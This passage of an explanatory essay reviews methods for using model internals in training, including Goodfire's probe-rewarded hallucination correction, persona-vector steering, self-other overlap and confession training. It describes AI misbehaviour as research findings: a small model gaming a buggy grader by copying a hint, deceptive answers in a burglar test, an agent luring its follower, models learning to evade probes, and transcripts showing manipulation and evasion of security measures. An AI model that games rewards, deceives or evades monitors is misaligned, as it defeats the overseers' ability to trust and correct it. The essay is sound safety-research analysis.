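Both probes are more elaborate than the weighted sum described earlier. The second uses attention, which means it learns which words in the claim matter most and gives their activations more weight in its estimate. Because such a probe can do some computing of its own, its success is weaker evidence that Gemma already had a finished concept of a false claim than a simple weighted sum's success would be.

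In validation, the probe scored a randomly chosen false claim higher than a randomly chosen claim that was not false about 94% of the time. In use, Goodfire set the system to act on any claim with an estimate of 0.7 or more. About 85% of the claims it flagged were false, but it caught only 56% of the false ones.

### Maintaining, retracting or correcting a claim

When the probe flags a claim, Gemma reconsiders it in a separate context. The prompt presents the text as a student's work and the claim as one that a grader has queried. Gemma must choose whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, then write a short continuation that does so.

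Gemma was bad at this before training. It maintained 39% of 1.1 million false claims, retracted 13% and tried to correct 48%. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the claim, and most of the others missed the error. Retractions are easier because Gemma only has to identify what was wrong and withdraw it, and 69% succeeded. Gemini graded these attempts using web search, and Goodfire used the grades to train two more probes. One estimates the probability that a correction fixes the claim, and the other the probability that a retraction withdraws the right thing.

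Reinforcement learning then uses two copies of Gemma, a student that is trained and a copy that stays frozen. For each flagged claim, the student generates 32 continuations. The frozen copy processes them, and the probes take its activations as input. A probe's estimate, kept between 0.1 and 0.95, becomes the reward.

The probes don't measure style, so the frozen copy also evaluates each continuation in writing. An illegible continuation gets a reward of −0.2, and one that is vague or mentions the grader gets 0. A correction that replaces the error with something less specific gets at most 0.65.

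If retractions paid as well as corrections, the student could simply retract everything. Goodfire therefore reduces their reward:

reward for a retraction = 0.65 × (p − λ)

Here p is the probe's estimate and λ is a penalty that changes after every step. If r is the share of continuations that are retractions, the update is

new λ = λ + 0.2 × (r − 0.4)

λ rises by 0.02 when half of the continuations are retractions and falls when fewer than 40% are. With λ at 0.1, a retraction that the probe rates at 0.8 earns about 0.46, less than a correction rated at 0.5. So the reward depends on much besides the probe's rating, including Goodfire's view of how often a model should correct itself rather than back down.

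The rules provide no reward for standing by a claim. This does little harm on average, since most flagged claims are false, but it trained the model to give up correct claims too. Before training, Gemma stood by between 29% and 44% of the correct claims that the probe had wrongly flagged. After training, it stood by almost none of them. Giving up a correct claim whenever someone questions it is a fault much like sycophancy, and here it came from the design of the reward, not from a mistake by the probe that scores corrections.

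### What the 58% reduction consists of

Goodfire tested the trained model on 999 new questions, with Gemini again deciding which claims were false. In these tests, the model wrote 32 continuations for each flagged claim. A majority vote determined whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and the system added the continuation that the probes rated highest to the answer. The model then continued writing from there.

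The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations. The figures below come from one of the three training runs.

| Condition | False claims per answer | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | none |
| Trained model, answering without help | 15.7 | 10% |
| Trained model, with corrections and retractions placed in the text | 9.4 | 46% |
| The same, after subtracting the claims that these resolve | 7.3 | 58% |

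Across the runs, 10 points of the reduction came from the trained model, which makes fewer false claims even when nothing interrupts it. Another 35 came from inserting corrections and retractions in the text. After writing "actually, let me check that", a model seems to write more carefully, and it no longer builds on the error it has withdrawn. The last 13 came from the claims that these corrections and retractions resolved.

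In the run shown, the probe caught 5.2 false claims per answer, and the model fixed or retracted about 3.1 of them (59%). The model also spoiled about one correct claim per answer, for a net gain of 2.1. A retracted claim counts as resolved, although the reader still sees the false sentence before the retraction. Across all three runs, the model fixed 22% of the false claims that the probe caught, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%.

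Much of the 58% does not depend on training with probes as the reward. The untrained Gemma reached about 31% with the same detection probes and its own corrections placed in the text. Using Goodfire's formula on the run in the table, I get about 56% for the trained model with one continuation per claim. Training therefore added roughly 25 points, and choosing the best of 32 continuations added two or three.

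The 10 points from the model itself may be the most informative part. Training rewarded the student only for short continuations about flagged claims, written in a separate context, yet the student also made fewer false claims when it answered questions normally. For comparison, Goodfire used supervised fine-tuning to train Gemma to reproduce the corrections and retractions collected for the probes. That model reached 39.4% with the full system, but made no fewer false claims when answering without help. Goodfire evaluated it in a single run, so the comparison is only suggestive.

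Goodfire also tested whether it needed the activations. It had the untrained Gemma rate its own continuations from 1 to 10, and compared choosing by these ratings with choosing by the probes' estimates. With 256 continuations to choose from, choosing by the probes' estimates resolved about 34% of the false claims the system had caught, and choosing by Gemma's ratings resolved about 22%. In an earlier version of the project, Goodfire had used such ratings as the reward, and the model came to hallucinate more.

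Goodfire concludes that Gemma's activations contain a ranking that Gemma cannot express when prompted. That may be true, but some of the probes' advantage could come from their training on hundreds of thousands of grades from Gemini, whereas Gemma had only a prompt.

### Cost and side effects

Goodfire estimates that using Gemini with web search as the judge for the first 300 training steps would have cost $344,064, based on 32,768 searches per step at $35 per thousand. Computing the rewards with probes cost $3,818, about one-ninetieth as much, for 128 graphics processors running about 12.4 hours at $2.40 an hour each. The same money would have paid for only three to five steps of judging by Gemini.

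The Gemini figure counts only search fees, so the real bill would have been higher, although a more accurate judge might have needed fewer steps. Neither figure includes the cost of the labels. Gemini must have made about a million requests to check claims, and about 660,000 more to grade corrections and retractions. If each request cost one search at the same rate, the labels would add about $58,000, and a single run with the probes would be five to six times cheaper. Later runs could reuse the probes and would be closer to 90 times cheaper.

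The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 before, so fewer claims don't explain the drop in hallucinations. On ten standard tests, its scores stayed within about one point of the original model's, except on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where its score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini compared 999 pairs of unassisted answers and preferred the trained model's in 50.9% of them.

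Placing corrections in the text had a more visible side effect. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken retraction near the start disrupted the rest of the answer. Asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model first corrected an error about the facts. It then wrote that it was not familiar with any case of that name, and the rest of the answer alternated between discussing the case and denying knowledge of it. Goodfire expects a stronger model, and training with the corrections in place, to remove the problem.

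Another weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades. If Gemini consistently mistakes some kind of true claim for a false one, the probes will have learned the same mistake, and the evaluation will count that mistake as correct. Goodfire's staff checked over 500 random examples by hand, doing their own searches, which reduces this problem but does not rule it out.

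### A detector, its predictor and RLFR

RLFR resembles the mechanism that Byrnes proposes for the brain. Gemini with web search plays the role of the innate detector, and the probe, like the short-term predictor, learns to predict the detector's verdicts, in this case from Gemma's activations. Nobody had to specify where in Gemma the relevant concept was represented, and once trained, the probe can replace Gemini.

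But the genome can supply only a crude innate detector as a teacher, whereas RLFR uses Gemini, which already has a concept of a false claim, knows more than Gemma does, and can look things up. RLFR is good evidence that a predictor can find a useful concept when it has a reliable teacher, but it does not test the harder part of Byrnes's hypothesis, that a very simple teacher is enough. Developers would be closer to the genome's position if they wanted to train a model that knew more than any available judge.

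The brain's detector also keeps correcting its predictor. Goodfire trained its probes once and then froze them, so any errors they had at the start of reinforcement learning lasted until the end. Goodfire reports that after training, the probes were as useful on the student's activations as on the original model's.

Byrnes's predictor reads the cortex of the person who is learning, whereas RLFR's probe reads the activations of a frozen copy as it processes the student's text. If the student wrote the same sentence after the same preceding text, once by mistake and once as a lie, the frozen copy would compute the same activations and the probe would give the same reward. RLFR's reward is therefore output-only by the definition given earlier, although it comes from a network's internal activity.

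RLFR's reward is therefore similar to an ordinary reward model. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, noted the likeness between reward models and probes in the discussion of his 2026 essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. A reward model whose last step is a weighted sum of activations is in effect a probe on its own final layer. RLFR differs in that Goodfire left the network beneath the probes unchanged, read its middle layers, and trained the probes on facts that Gemini had checked instead of on preferences.

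Goodfire argues that using a small probe on fixed activations limits what the reward can learn by accident. An ordinary reward model is a large network, and developers may adjust all of it to fit the labels, so it can fit them in many ways. A small probe has fewer ways to do so. The argument is plausible, but even a small probe inherits any confusion in its training examples.

The frozen copy and the student also began as the same model, so the copy's representation of a claim it reads is probably close to the student's when writing it, at least early in training. The copy still couldn't distinguish an honest mistake from a lie. To reward honesty, a designer would need to base the reward on the student's own activations or have some other check on what the student believes.

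### Internal signals that did not help

Gemma's activations contained useful information about false claims, but a signal that correlates with success may still be useless as a target. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (ICML 2026) tested this with Octo-Base, a robot-control model, in simulation. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the model's activations. Some varied with the task and its stage, and in a small pilot some were associated with success.

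The researchers then made these features into a score, without any training. At each point the program proposed several short sequences of movements, and the robot carried out the one with the highest score. The chosen sequences scored much higher than randomly chosen ones. But the robot completed its task in only one of four episodes, the same as when the researchers chose sequences at random or scored them with random features. Without this selection step, the program had succeeded in all four.

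The test covered only four episodes, and the researchers had picked ones in which the unmodified program succeeded, so the feature score could at best have matched it. Random choice did just as badly, which suggests that much of the harm came from interrupting the program's own way of choosing movements. The features therefore gave no useful guidance in this test, but the study is weaker evidence on whether they did any damage themselves.

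Goodfire's probes had an advantage here because they were trained on Gemini's judgments about the outcome Goodfire wanted. The robot's features came from a method that uses no information about success, and the researchers checked afterwards whether those features were related to success.

But training on verdicts is not always enough. In a student project, a simple probe that predicted correct answers from a language model's activations caused a loss of 25 percentage points when it supplied the reward. The same probe did no harm when it served only as a baseline, a number that training subtracts from the reward to reduce noise. A baseline does not change which answers get the highest reward on average. The students concluded that the less influence a probe has on the learning signal, the better the result.

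How a training method scales rewards can also make a weak signal dangerous. In another recent experiment, language models played a text-based household game and earned a small bonus for predicting what would happen next. Their predictions became almost perfect, but their success at the tasks fell to zero. The cause was a common training step that subtracts the group's average from each reward, then divides the result by the spread within the group. If a group consists of two failed attempts with bonuses of 0.01 and 0.02, this step turns the bonuses into −1 and +1, and it would do the same if they were a hundred times smaller. When the experimenters removed only the division, performance returned to normal. The bonus didn't come from activations, but the same step could amplify small differences in a probe's scores. Goodfire may have avoided the problem because it measures the spread over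 a whole batch of claims rather than within each group of 32 continuations.

A probe can also be accurate and still add nothing. In a small experiment, an independent researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, to evaluate strings of additions and subtractions. The researcher planted a bug in the grading program so that it also accepted the answer obtained by treating every minus sign as a plus. At first the model never found the bug. The researcher then printed that wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, included an example that copied it, and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the model stopped doing arithmetic and copied the hint every time.

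The researcher trained a probe to tell copied answers from honest ones. It scored 0.998 on new cases, and Goodfire's detection probe scored 0.94 on the same scale. But comparing the answer with the hint separated the two every time, and the size of the answer alone scored 0.98, because leaving out the subtractions makes a total larger. Before the model began to write, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe did little better than guessing.

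The researcher next tried to produce a cheat that was harder to see by accepting only answers with at least four lines of working. The model could have written plausible steps and then given the hinted number, but it never did. It learned to do the sums, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The experiment used one very small model and one run of each kind, so larger models could well behave differently.

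Training a probe requires labels, and producing labels requires some way to check the answer. If checking is as easy as comparing two numbers, developers can use the check itself as the reward. If nobody can check the answer, there are no labels to train the probe on. Probes seem most useful where checking is possible but takes too much work to repeat millions of times, as with factual claims. Honesty may partly fit this description, since researchers can arrange situations in which they know that a model is lying, but the probe would then have to recognise lies that nobody arranged.

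### Training signal or inspection tool?

Some AI safety researchers think developers should not use such readouts in training. They worry that a model may learn to satisfy a detector without changing its behavior. They would rather save tools that read a model's internals for testing after training. A developer could then use them to look for deception or hidden aims, and trust the result because training never rewarded the model for passing.

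One critic of Nanda's essay argued that developers who train on behaviour can still examine the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, and then the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have no deeper level left to examine. The critic also expects developers to adopt any internal reward that works commercially unless somebody has already shown that it undermines these checks, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

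Nanda replies that all training optimises some stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no reason in principle to allow behaviour as a stand-in but forbid activations. Some aims may be easier to specify using a model's activations than its behaviour, such as acting well for the right reasons rather than only because someone is watching. He also doubts that the independent test is worth as much as its defenders assume, writing, "We don't have lie detectors that I trust." If simple probes stop working, more complex probes or other interpretability tools may still work.

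Nanda considers it safer to add a probe's score to the reward, as Goodfire does, than to compute through the probe how each of the model's weights should change, which gives training far more detailed instructions. He also worries that developers who retrain the probe every hundred steps or so could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. If the probe stays fixed, he expects that they could probably train a new one afterwards. Another reader questioned whether he had given an argument that retraining is dangerous, since a model that has changed its representations once in a way that a new probe can follow might keep doing so. If Nanda is right, the brain's predictor is an awkward example for AI developers to follow, because it relies on the kind of continual correction he worries about.

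In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist Thomas McGrath accepts that the tension is real and proposes using different tools for training and testing. Developers would train with tools that need little compute, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. They would test with tools that need more, such as activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. The extra compute matters less in testing because a developer needs to test a model thoroughly only once before release. McGrath notes that this division works only to the extent that the two sets of tools differ, and that many of them share assumptions about how networks store concepts. He calls the solutions hypothetical and wants extensive tests before anyone uses them on the most advanced models.

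Critics suspected that Goodfire meant to sell such methods to the leading AI companies. Nanda thought this would be a poor plan, since there are only about five possible customers and each could redo the work itself. He also thought these companies were unlikely to adopt the methods soon, because changing their training systems would be painful. Others disagreed, and one commenter estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take him a few days at most. Nanda agreed that this method would be easier to adopt than the others.

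The large laboratories do not seem to have published any rule on using probes as rewards. Nanda describes the convention as allowing training on behaviour, discouraging training on the chain of thought, and ignoring the internals. His critic says developers have not followed even the part about the chain of thought, since Anthropic originally trained against it and OpenAI still does in a method called deliberative alignment.

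Laboratories' published work mostly describes inspecting models. Anthropic tried activation oracles and sparse-autoencoder features, among other methods, in the alignment assessment of a model it released in early 2026. Its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview describes large-scale monitoring of the model's activations in transcripts from reinforcement learning. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, describes an automated system that picks out transcripts in which some feature is unusually active. The system found episodes of manipulation, evasion of security measures, and rule-breaking that coincided with a feature for guilt. Anthropic's researchers are also building new inspection tools. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation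 in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description.

Inspection can influence training too. If developers find a worrying episode, change the training tasks and train again, they are selecting for models that pass the inspection. But a team might make a few dozen such decisions over the life of a model, whereas Goodfire's training run used nearly ten million reward scores in 300 steps. Goodfire says it was easier for the student to learn the behaviour than to evade the probes, but that more training could change this result.

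## How else can training act on a concept such as honesty?

RLFR turns a concept into a score, and a model can sometimes raise the score without improving at what it is meant to measure. Developers can also add the concept to the model's activations during training, change how the model represents itself and others, reward honesty only in a separate report, or apply only part of each update.

### Adding the trait during training

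Anthropic published a method in 2025 based on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. The procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, set out the steps. A language model answers a set of questions while playing the trait, and again while playing its opposite. Another model discards the answers that don't fit. The researchers run the model of interest on both sets, average its activations at each layer, and subtract:

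v = (average with the trait) − (average with its opposite)

Adding v to the model's activations brings out the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. The obvious use is to subtract v whenever the finished model runs. In preventative steering, developers instead add v while they fine-tune the model on data that would teach it the trait:

h_new = h + εv

Here h is the activation vector at one layer and ε sets the strength. The developers stop adding v when training ends.

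Adding a bad trait during training could keep a model from learning it. As an invented example, suppose the model produces an activation of 1 along v, but the data fit best with 3. Ordinary training changes the weights until the model produces 3. If the developers add 2, the total is already 3, so the weights can stay as they are, and the activation returns to 1 when they stop. If the developers add 4, the total is 5, and training changes the weights until the model produces −1, which brings the total back to 3.

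Grant and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. They fine-tuned it on malicious advice, asked it twenty questions ten times each, and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. Without protection the model scored about 92. With ε at 2 it scored about 33, and on milder data the score fell from 34 to about 1. A random vector of the same length made almost no difference, and neither did the vector for sycophancy. In a model that had already learned the trait, continued training with steering lowered the score by 61 points compared with the same training without it.

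The usual explanation is that the vector supplies the trait, so the model doesn't have to learn it. That corresponds to adding 2 in the example, and it should make the data easier to predict. Grant and colleagues found that the vector made the data easier to predict only up to a strength of about 1. Protection kept improving well past that strength, and the evil score was down to about 3 at a strength of 9. So at the strengths that protect best, the vector seems to overshoot, and training pushes back against it. The protected model's activations were further from evil after training than before it.

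Animal learning has a fairly close counterpart called blocking. A rat that has learned that a tone precedes a shock learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone, because the tone already predicts the shock and leaves almost no error to learn from. If two cues together predict a stronger shock than the rat receives, both lose strength, which resembles the overshoot. The two cases share an error-correcting rule, but no known drive adds an unwanted trait to an animal's brain to keep it from learning that trait.

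Overshooting can also block harmless learning. After training on malicious answers written in capital letters, an unprotected model used capitals 99% of the time, compared with 51% for a model steered at a strength of 2. Stronger steering reduced their use further. Results also vary by trait. For hallucination, steering at a strength of 2 reduced the score only from 99 to 86.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked for damage that ordinary tests of ability would miss. They steered two Qwen models and a Llama model away from sycophancy or hallucination, then checked whether the models still refused harmful requests. Steering hardly changed general knowledge or coherence, but it did change refusals. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had badly weakened refusal, and strong steering reversed much of this. On one test, the share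 of harmful requests that the larger Qwen model complied with fell from 91% to 6%, although its hallucination score was still 70. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, compliance rose from 8% to 12% on one test and fell on another. Each figure comes from a single run, but the hallucination result is large and appears in all three models. A vector extracted for one trait can evidently affect another.

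Developers can do something similar with words alone, through inoculation prompting. They train the model on examples that include an instruction to show the bad trait, then leave the instruction out after training. Grant and colleagues tried nine such prompts for sycophancy, one at a time. The trained models averaged 5.6 for sycophancy, compared with 94 after training without a prompt. The prompts were much less effective than steering at removing a trait that a model already had. But they don't require anyone to find the trait in the activations, because the model already understands the instruction.

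### Making self and other more alike

Self-other overlap training acts on the relation between two representations, without using a direction for honesty. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) took the idea from research on empathy, which has found that people's brain activity when they are in pain partly resembles their brain activity when they watch someone else in pain. People who have performed extreme acts of altruism show more of this overlap than usual in the anterior insula, a region involved in empathy. The overlap is smaller in people with psychopathic traits.

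The training uses pairs of prompts. One tells the model that it wants to steal an object and asks which room it would suggest to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob has the goal and receives the suggestion. The researchers run the model on both and compute

D = average of (a_self − a_other)²

where each a is the activation of one unit at a chosen layer. Gradient descent then reduces D, and nobody scores the model's answers.

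In the main test, the model wants an expensive object and knows which room it is in. Bob also wants the object and asks the model where it is. If the model recommends the room with the cheap object instead, that counts as deception. Carauleanu and colleagues also tested the models on a treasure hunt and an escape room, neither of which appeared in the training prompts. They used MT-Bench, a general test of answer quality, to check whether the models had become less capable.

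| Model | Deceptive answers, burglar test | Treasure hunt | Escape room | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 74% → 17% | 100% → 99.7% | 99% → 59% | 7.26 → 7.30 |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% → 9% | 100% → 0% | 99% → 7% | 8.81 → 8.40 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% → 3% | 99.6% → 0% | 100% → 0.5% | 8.96 → 8.50 |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. In the treasure hunt, training on one scene transferred to every other scene in the two larger models, but not to all of them in the smallest.

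These results are impressive for about an hour of fine-tuning on one graphics processor, but they are weak evidence about honesty in general. In the burglar test, the room that the model would recommend to itself is also the honest answer to Bob, so a model that treats the two questions alike will answer honestly whether or not it values honesty. Treating self and other alike would do harm where the two should differ. For example, a user who asks an assistant to book them a flight doesn't want it to book one for itself. The researchers did check that the models could still tell their own beliefs from Bob's, but with only one kind of question. Only the largest model lost any accuracy, falling from 100% to 95%.

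Their second experiment shows the same weakness more plainly. Two small agents move around a simulated space with a real goal and a fake one. The blue agent knows which is which, and the red agent follows it. Blue earns a reward for luring red to the fake goal. The overlap loss compared blue's activations when red was out of range with its activations on the same scene with red placed nearby. Another term kept blue's movements close to the original agent's. After this training, blue behaved much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive. But the loss trains blue to respond as though red were absent, and an agent that ignores its follower can't help it or trick it.

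### Would the overlap last?

Byrnes doubts that overlap between concepts of self and other could survive in a learner that keeps learning from its own rewards. He gives an example in the discussion of Carauleanu's talk *Towards empathy in RL agents and beyond*. Someone values eating a cookie at 10 and, because their concepts of themselves and Joe overlap, values Joe's eating one at 2. When Joe eats a cookie, this person's reward is 0. The learning rule corrects the difference of −2 as a prediction error, so with a learning rate of 0.2 the value they place on Joe's eating falls to 1.6, then to 1.28, and after ten cookies to about 0.2.

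*Against empathy-by-default* makes the same argument against Beren Millidge, who proposed in 2023 that empathy arises naturally in any brain that learns to predict reward. Millidge reasons that "I am happy" and "someone else is happy" have similar representations, so a value learned for one carries over to the other. Byrnes replies that tofu and feta also look alike, but people who like tofu don't keep liking feta for that reason once they've tasted it. A child might feel warmly about feta before the first bite, and a baby might enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but Byrnes thinks experience soon corrects both reactions.

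One commenter suggested that childhood could supply the missing reward. A child depends on the people around it, so their wellbeing predicts its own. Byrnes answered that people drop many childhood habits once their situation changes, and that they would also stop caring about their parents' happiness when they became financially independent.

Carauleanu replied to the cookie case that people may tolerate small prediction errors when little is at stake, as monkeys gamble more readily for small amounts of juice. Byrnes found this unrealistic, because people have no doubt about who will eat the cookie. Carauleanu also thought that the brain probably has some special mechanism that protects the overlap, and Byrnes agrees. In the mechanism Byrnes sketches, the predictor that learns a person's own feelings stops learning while attention is on someone else, so Zoe's stress can't teach it that stress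 is harmless. On his account, overlap in meaning is permanent and useful, since the same concept of stress covers both people, but turning that overlap into a motive takes additional circuitry.

How far the objection applies to language models depends on what training, if any, follows the overlap training. A model can't unlearn anything once its weights stop changing. In the experiment with the two agents, the reward for deception stayed in place, which is the pressure Byrnes has in mind, but the researchers applied the overlap loss throughout. To test the objection, researchers could switch that loss off and continue training on the deceptive reward. If the agent went back to luring its follower, overlap training would need to be the last step before release, or to run for as long as the model learns.

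Byrnes also questions whether lasting overlap would be enough. An AI that suffered whenever it saw people suffer might end the suffering by painlessly killing everyone. It might also learn to turn its attention away, or come to prefer the company of happy imaginary friends.

### Rewarding an honest report

In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a model to write confessions, a method Willison describes. The model first answers the user and earns the usual reward. It then writes a report on its answer, and a judge rewards the report only for honesty. Nothing in the report changes the reward for the answer, and the method doesn't target the model's internals.

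Keeping the two rewards separate matters because a single combined reward would teach the model to hide its faults. Suppose a bad answer fools the grader and earns 1, and an honest report earns 0.5. If the model lost the 1 by admitting the trick, confessing would earn 0.5 and denying would earn at least 1. With separate rewards, confessing earns 1.5. Denying earns 1 if the judge detects the lie and 1.5 if not, so lying in the report never earns more than telling the truth.

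This removes a reason to lie about the trick, but the model still has a reason to play it. Developers do learn what their grader missed. They then have to decide whether to use the confessions to lower the reward for similar answers in the next round of training. If they do, confessing indirectly reduces the model's reward.

The reward depends only on the model's output, so it shares the weakness Byrnes finds in such rewards. A judge can check a model's report that it altered a test file much more easily than its explanation of why it did so. The model may therefore learn to confess only what the judge could find out, so confessions should be most trustworthy about events that left a record.

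The brain has no obvious counterpart. When people admit to a theft, others usually treat them differently because of it, even if they take some pride in their honesty. The closest human arrangement is the confidential reporting of near misses in aviation, which largely protects pilots from punishment for the mistakes they report.

### Applying part of an update

A training example can teach more than its author intended. Goodfire illustrates this with texts that solve simple mathematics problems in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many of them gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire would like developers to be able to teach the mathematics without the pirate voice.

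The proposal starts by describing the update in terms of a sparse autoencoder's features. For each feature k, Goodfire computes

s_k = average over the text of z_k (f_k · g)

where z_k is how active the feature is, f_k is its direction, and g is the gradient, which shows how a change in the activations would affect the error. The scores indicate which features the example would affect most. In the pirate text these include features for pirate speech, but also for encouraging language and for phrases that begin with "So", which nobody meant to teach. Automatically generated labels let a developer, or a language model with written principles to follow, decide which of the changes to keep. Goodfire even suggests reversing some of them, so that examples of pirate speech would train a model out of it.

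Developers could deal with pirate speech more simply, for example by generating solutions in plain English. Goodfire acknowledges this, but its method would work on each example as it comes, without extra data. This advantage would matter more for a trait such as dishonesty, which developers may not notice in their data.

Goodfire says that deleting a concept's direction from the gradient fails to stop a model from learning the concept, because the model finds another way to learn it. Grant and colleagues tested this by removing the component along the evil vector at every layer throughout one pass over the malicious data. The model's evil score was 89.6, compared with 90.0 when they removed nothing. Forcing the component to point away from evil reduced the score to 0.5, but the model became incoherent if they kept this up for longer. The direction therefore influences the trait, but the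 model can acquire the trait without it.

Goodfire says that other algorithms allow selective learning, citing preventative steering and gradient routing among its inspirations, and that its current techniques can shape fairly simple behaviours. One critic in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* argues that selection could work only if developers understood every component of the update. Otherwise, the critic says, training would fit the data through the components they don't understand, and their tools would stop showing what the model has learned. The deletion result supports this argument for the crudest form of selection. Whether it also holds for subtler forms is an open question, which developers can partly answer by checking the trained model's behaviour as well as its features.

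The brain controls when particular circuits learn, and Byrnes's gated predictor depends on this. In *Reward Function Design*, he also considers whether developers could block only certain kinds of update to an AI's desires in certain situations, so that the AI doesn't fit the flaws in its reward too closely. Neither idea involves reading the content of an update and choosing among its parts, and no known brain mechanism does that.

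### What each method has to locate

| Method | What the designer has to find inside the model | What identifies the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Persona vector | A direction at one layer, separately for each model | Contrasting answers that a judge has sorted |
| Inoculation prompt | Nothing | An instruction in words |
| Self-other overlap | A suitable layer | Pairs of prompts that differ in whom they concern |
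| Confessions | Nothing | A judge who can check the report |
| Selection within an update | Every component through which the data could teach the trait | Labels on the features |

Adding an incomplete persona vector can still protect a model, because it changes what the whole network has to learn from the data. But selection within an update leaves open any route the designer has overlooked.

Prompts and confessions avoid the search for a concept inside the network because the model already knows what the words mean. A genome can't do this because a newborn doesn't understand instructions. Gradient routing, which Goodfire mentions, is closer to something a genome can do. Developers decide beforehand which part of the network will learn from which data, so they know where an ability should be. Genes seem to do a little of this when they fix where the brain's face patches will lie. To use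 gradient routing for honesty, though, developers would still have to identify which training examples are honest.

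## Does human kindness show that crude rewards can instil care for others?

Persona vectors, confessions and gradient routing all depend on somebody who can sort good examples from bad ones. Children manage with much less sorting. Nobody labels a child's thoughts as kind or unkind, yet most people grow up caring about others, and many give money to strangers on other continents. Some AI researchers take this as evidence that a fairly simple reward can make a learner care about something besides the reward. The argument has four steps:

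- The genome supplies only simple social rewards.
- Most people come to care about others for their own sake, including people they will never meet.
- The social rewards cause this care.
- Simple rewards can therefore produce real care, and a designer might use them to produce it in an AI.

One case is enough to prove that something is possible. How useful the human case is to an AI designer depends on how much the rewards contributed to kindness, compared with a human body and upbringing, and on how simple those rewards really are.

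### Sympathy Reward

Byrnes has the most detailed account of such a reward. *Social drives 1* (2025) describes one hypothetical circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem that receives a signal when another person is happy or distressed. The resulting reward depends on whether the brain treats the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about the one who receives the reward, which gives four kinds of reward.

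| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about the one who gets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: their liking or admiration feels good |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: picking a fight with them feels good |

Byrnes also thinks that bodily arousal scales the reward, and that arousal roughly tracks how important the other person seems. In simplified form,

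reward = f × a × v

where v is how well the other person seems to be doing, a is the arousal, and f is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. With invented numbers, a friend in pain (v = −5, a = 1) produces a reward of −5. The same pain in somebody who seems unimportant (a = 0.1) produces −0.5, and in an enemy it produces +5.

On this account, a friend's happiness comes to seem good in itself because we were thinking of it when rewards arrived, and Sympathy Reward has to keep reinforcing that association.

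### Distant aliens

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes imagines that Omega, an all-powerful being, offers him a button. If he presses it, a speck of dust will land in the eye of a human-like alien so far away that nothing from there can ever reach Earth. In exchange, Omega will prevent 100,000 people from catching HIV. Byrnes presses the button, knowing that nobody will ever find out. Omega returns every day with a worse offer. On the tenth day, the button would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for Byrnes's spouse, and he refuses.

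Byrnes compares himself with an AI that breaks small rules in a laboratory without getting caught. Both receive increasingly bad offers, and neither faces outside punishment. He expects that the AI would gradually come to accept the bad offers, because its output-only reward would detect nothing wrong. He expects that he would not, because he would know that the aliens were suffering and find the thought as unpleasant as stubbing a toe.

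It matters that the offers worsen gradually. If a learner's reluctance to harm distant aliens were only a forecast, it would fade a little with every offer the learner accepted, as the forecast about the spider under the bed did, and after enough days the learner might accept the last one. If the learner instead gets a negative reward whenever it thinks about the harm, it is corrected after every offer it accepts.

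The aliens in the story have no faces and communicate by gurgling, so none of the innate detectors for people would respond to them. Byrnes attributes his reaction to the gated predictor, which keeps responding when no person is present.

The example is a thought experiment in which one man predicts his own choice. He might refuse because of a principle he learned from others, or because he would be ashamed to accept, and Byrnes would attribute that shame to Approval Reward. People also show less concern in ordinary life. Many who would never destroy a planet for a bubble tea will buy the tea without reading the charity appeal next to the till. Most people do seem to care about distant strangers, but their concern depends heavily on whether the strangers come to mind.

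### Who gets sympathy and who doesn't

Some people have little sympathy for anyone. Byrnes thinks a typical sociopath has weak Sympathy Reward and weak Approval Reward. Sociopaths mostly grow up in the same kinds of families and schools as everyone else, so if he is right, the rewards contribute to care and upbringing cannot fully replace them.

Other people have sympathy but do not extend it to some of those who need it. Byrnes lists several ways this can happen. A person may not think about the sufferer at all. They may think about the sufferer without seeing them as a person, for example by attending to a deformity instead of a face, which is one form of dehumanisation. They may regard the sufferer as an enemy or as unimportant, or wrongly believe that the sufferer is doing fine. His example is indifference to the suffering of slaves.

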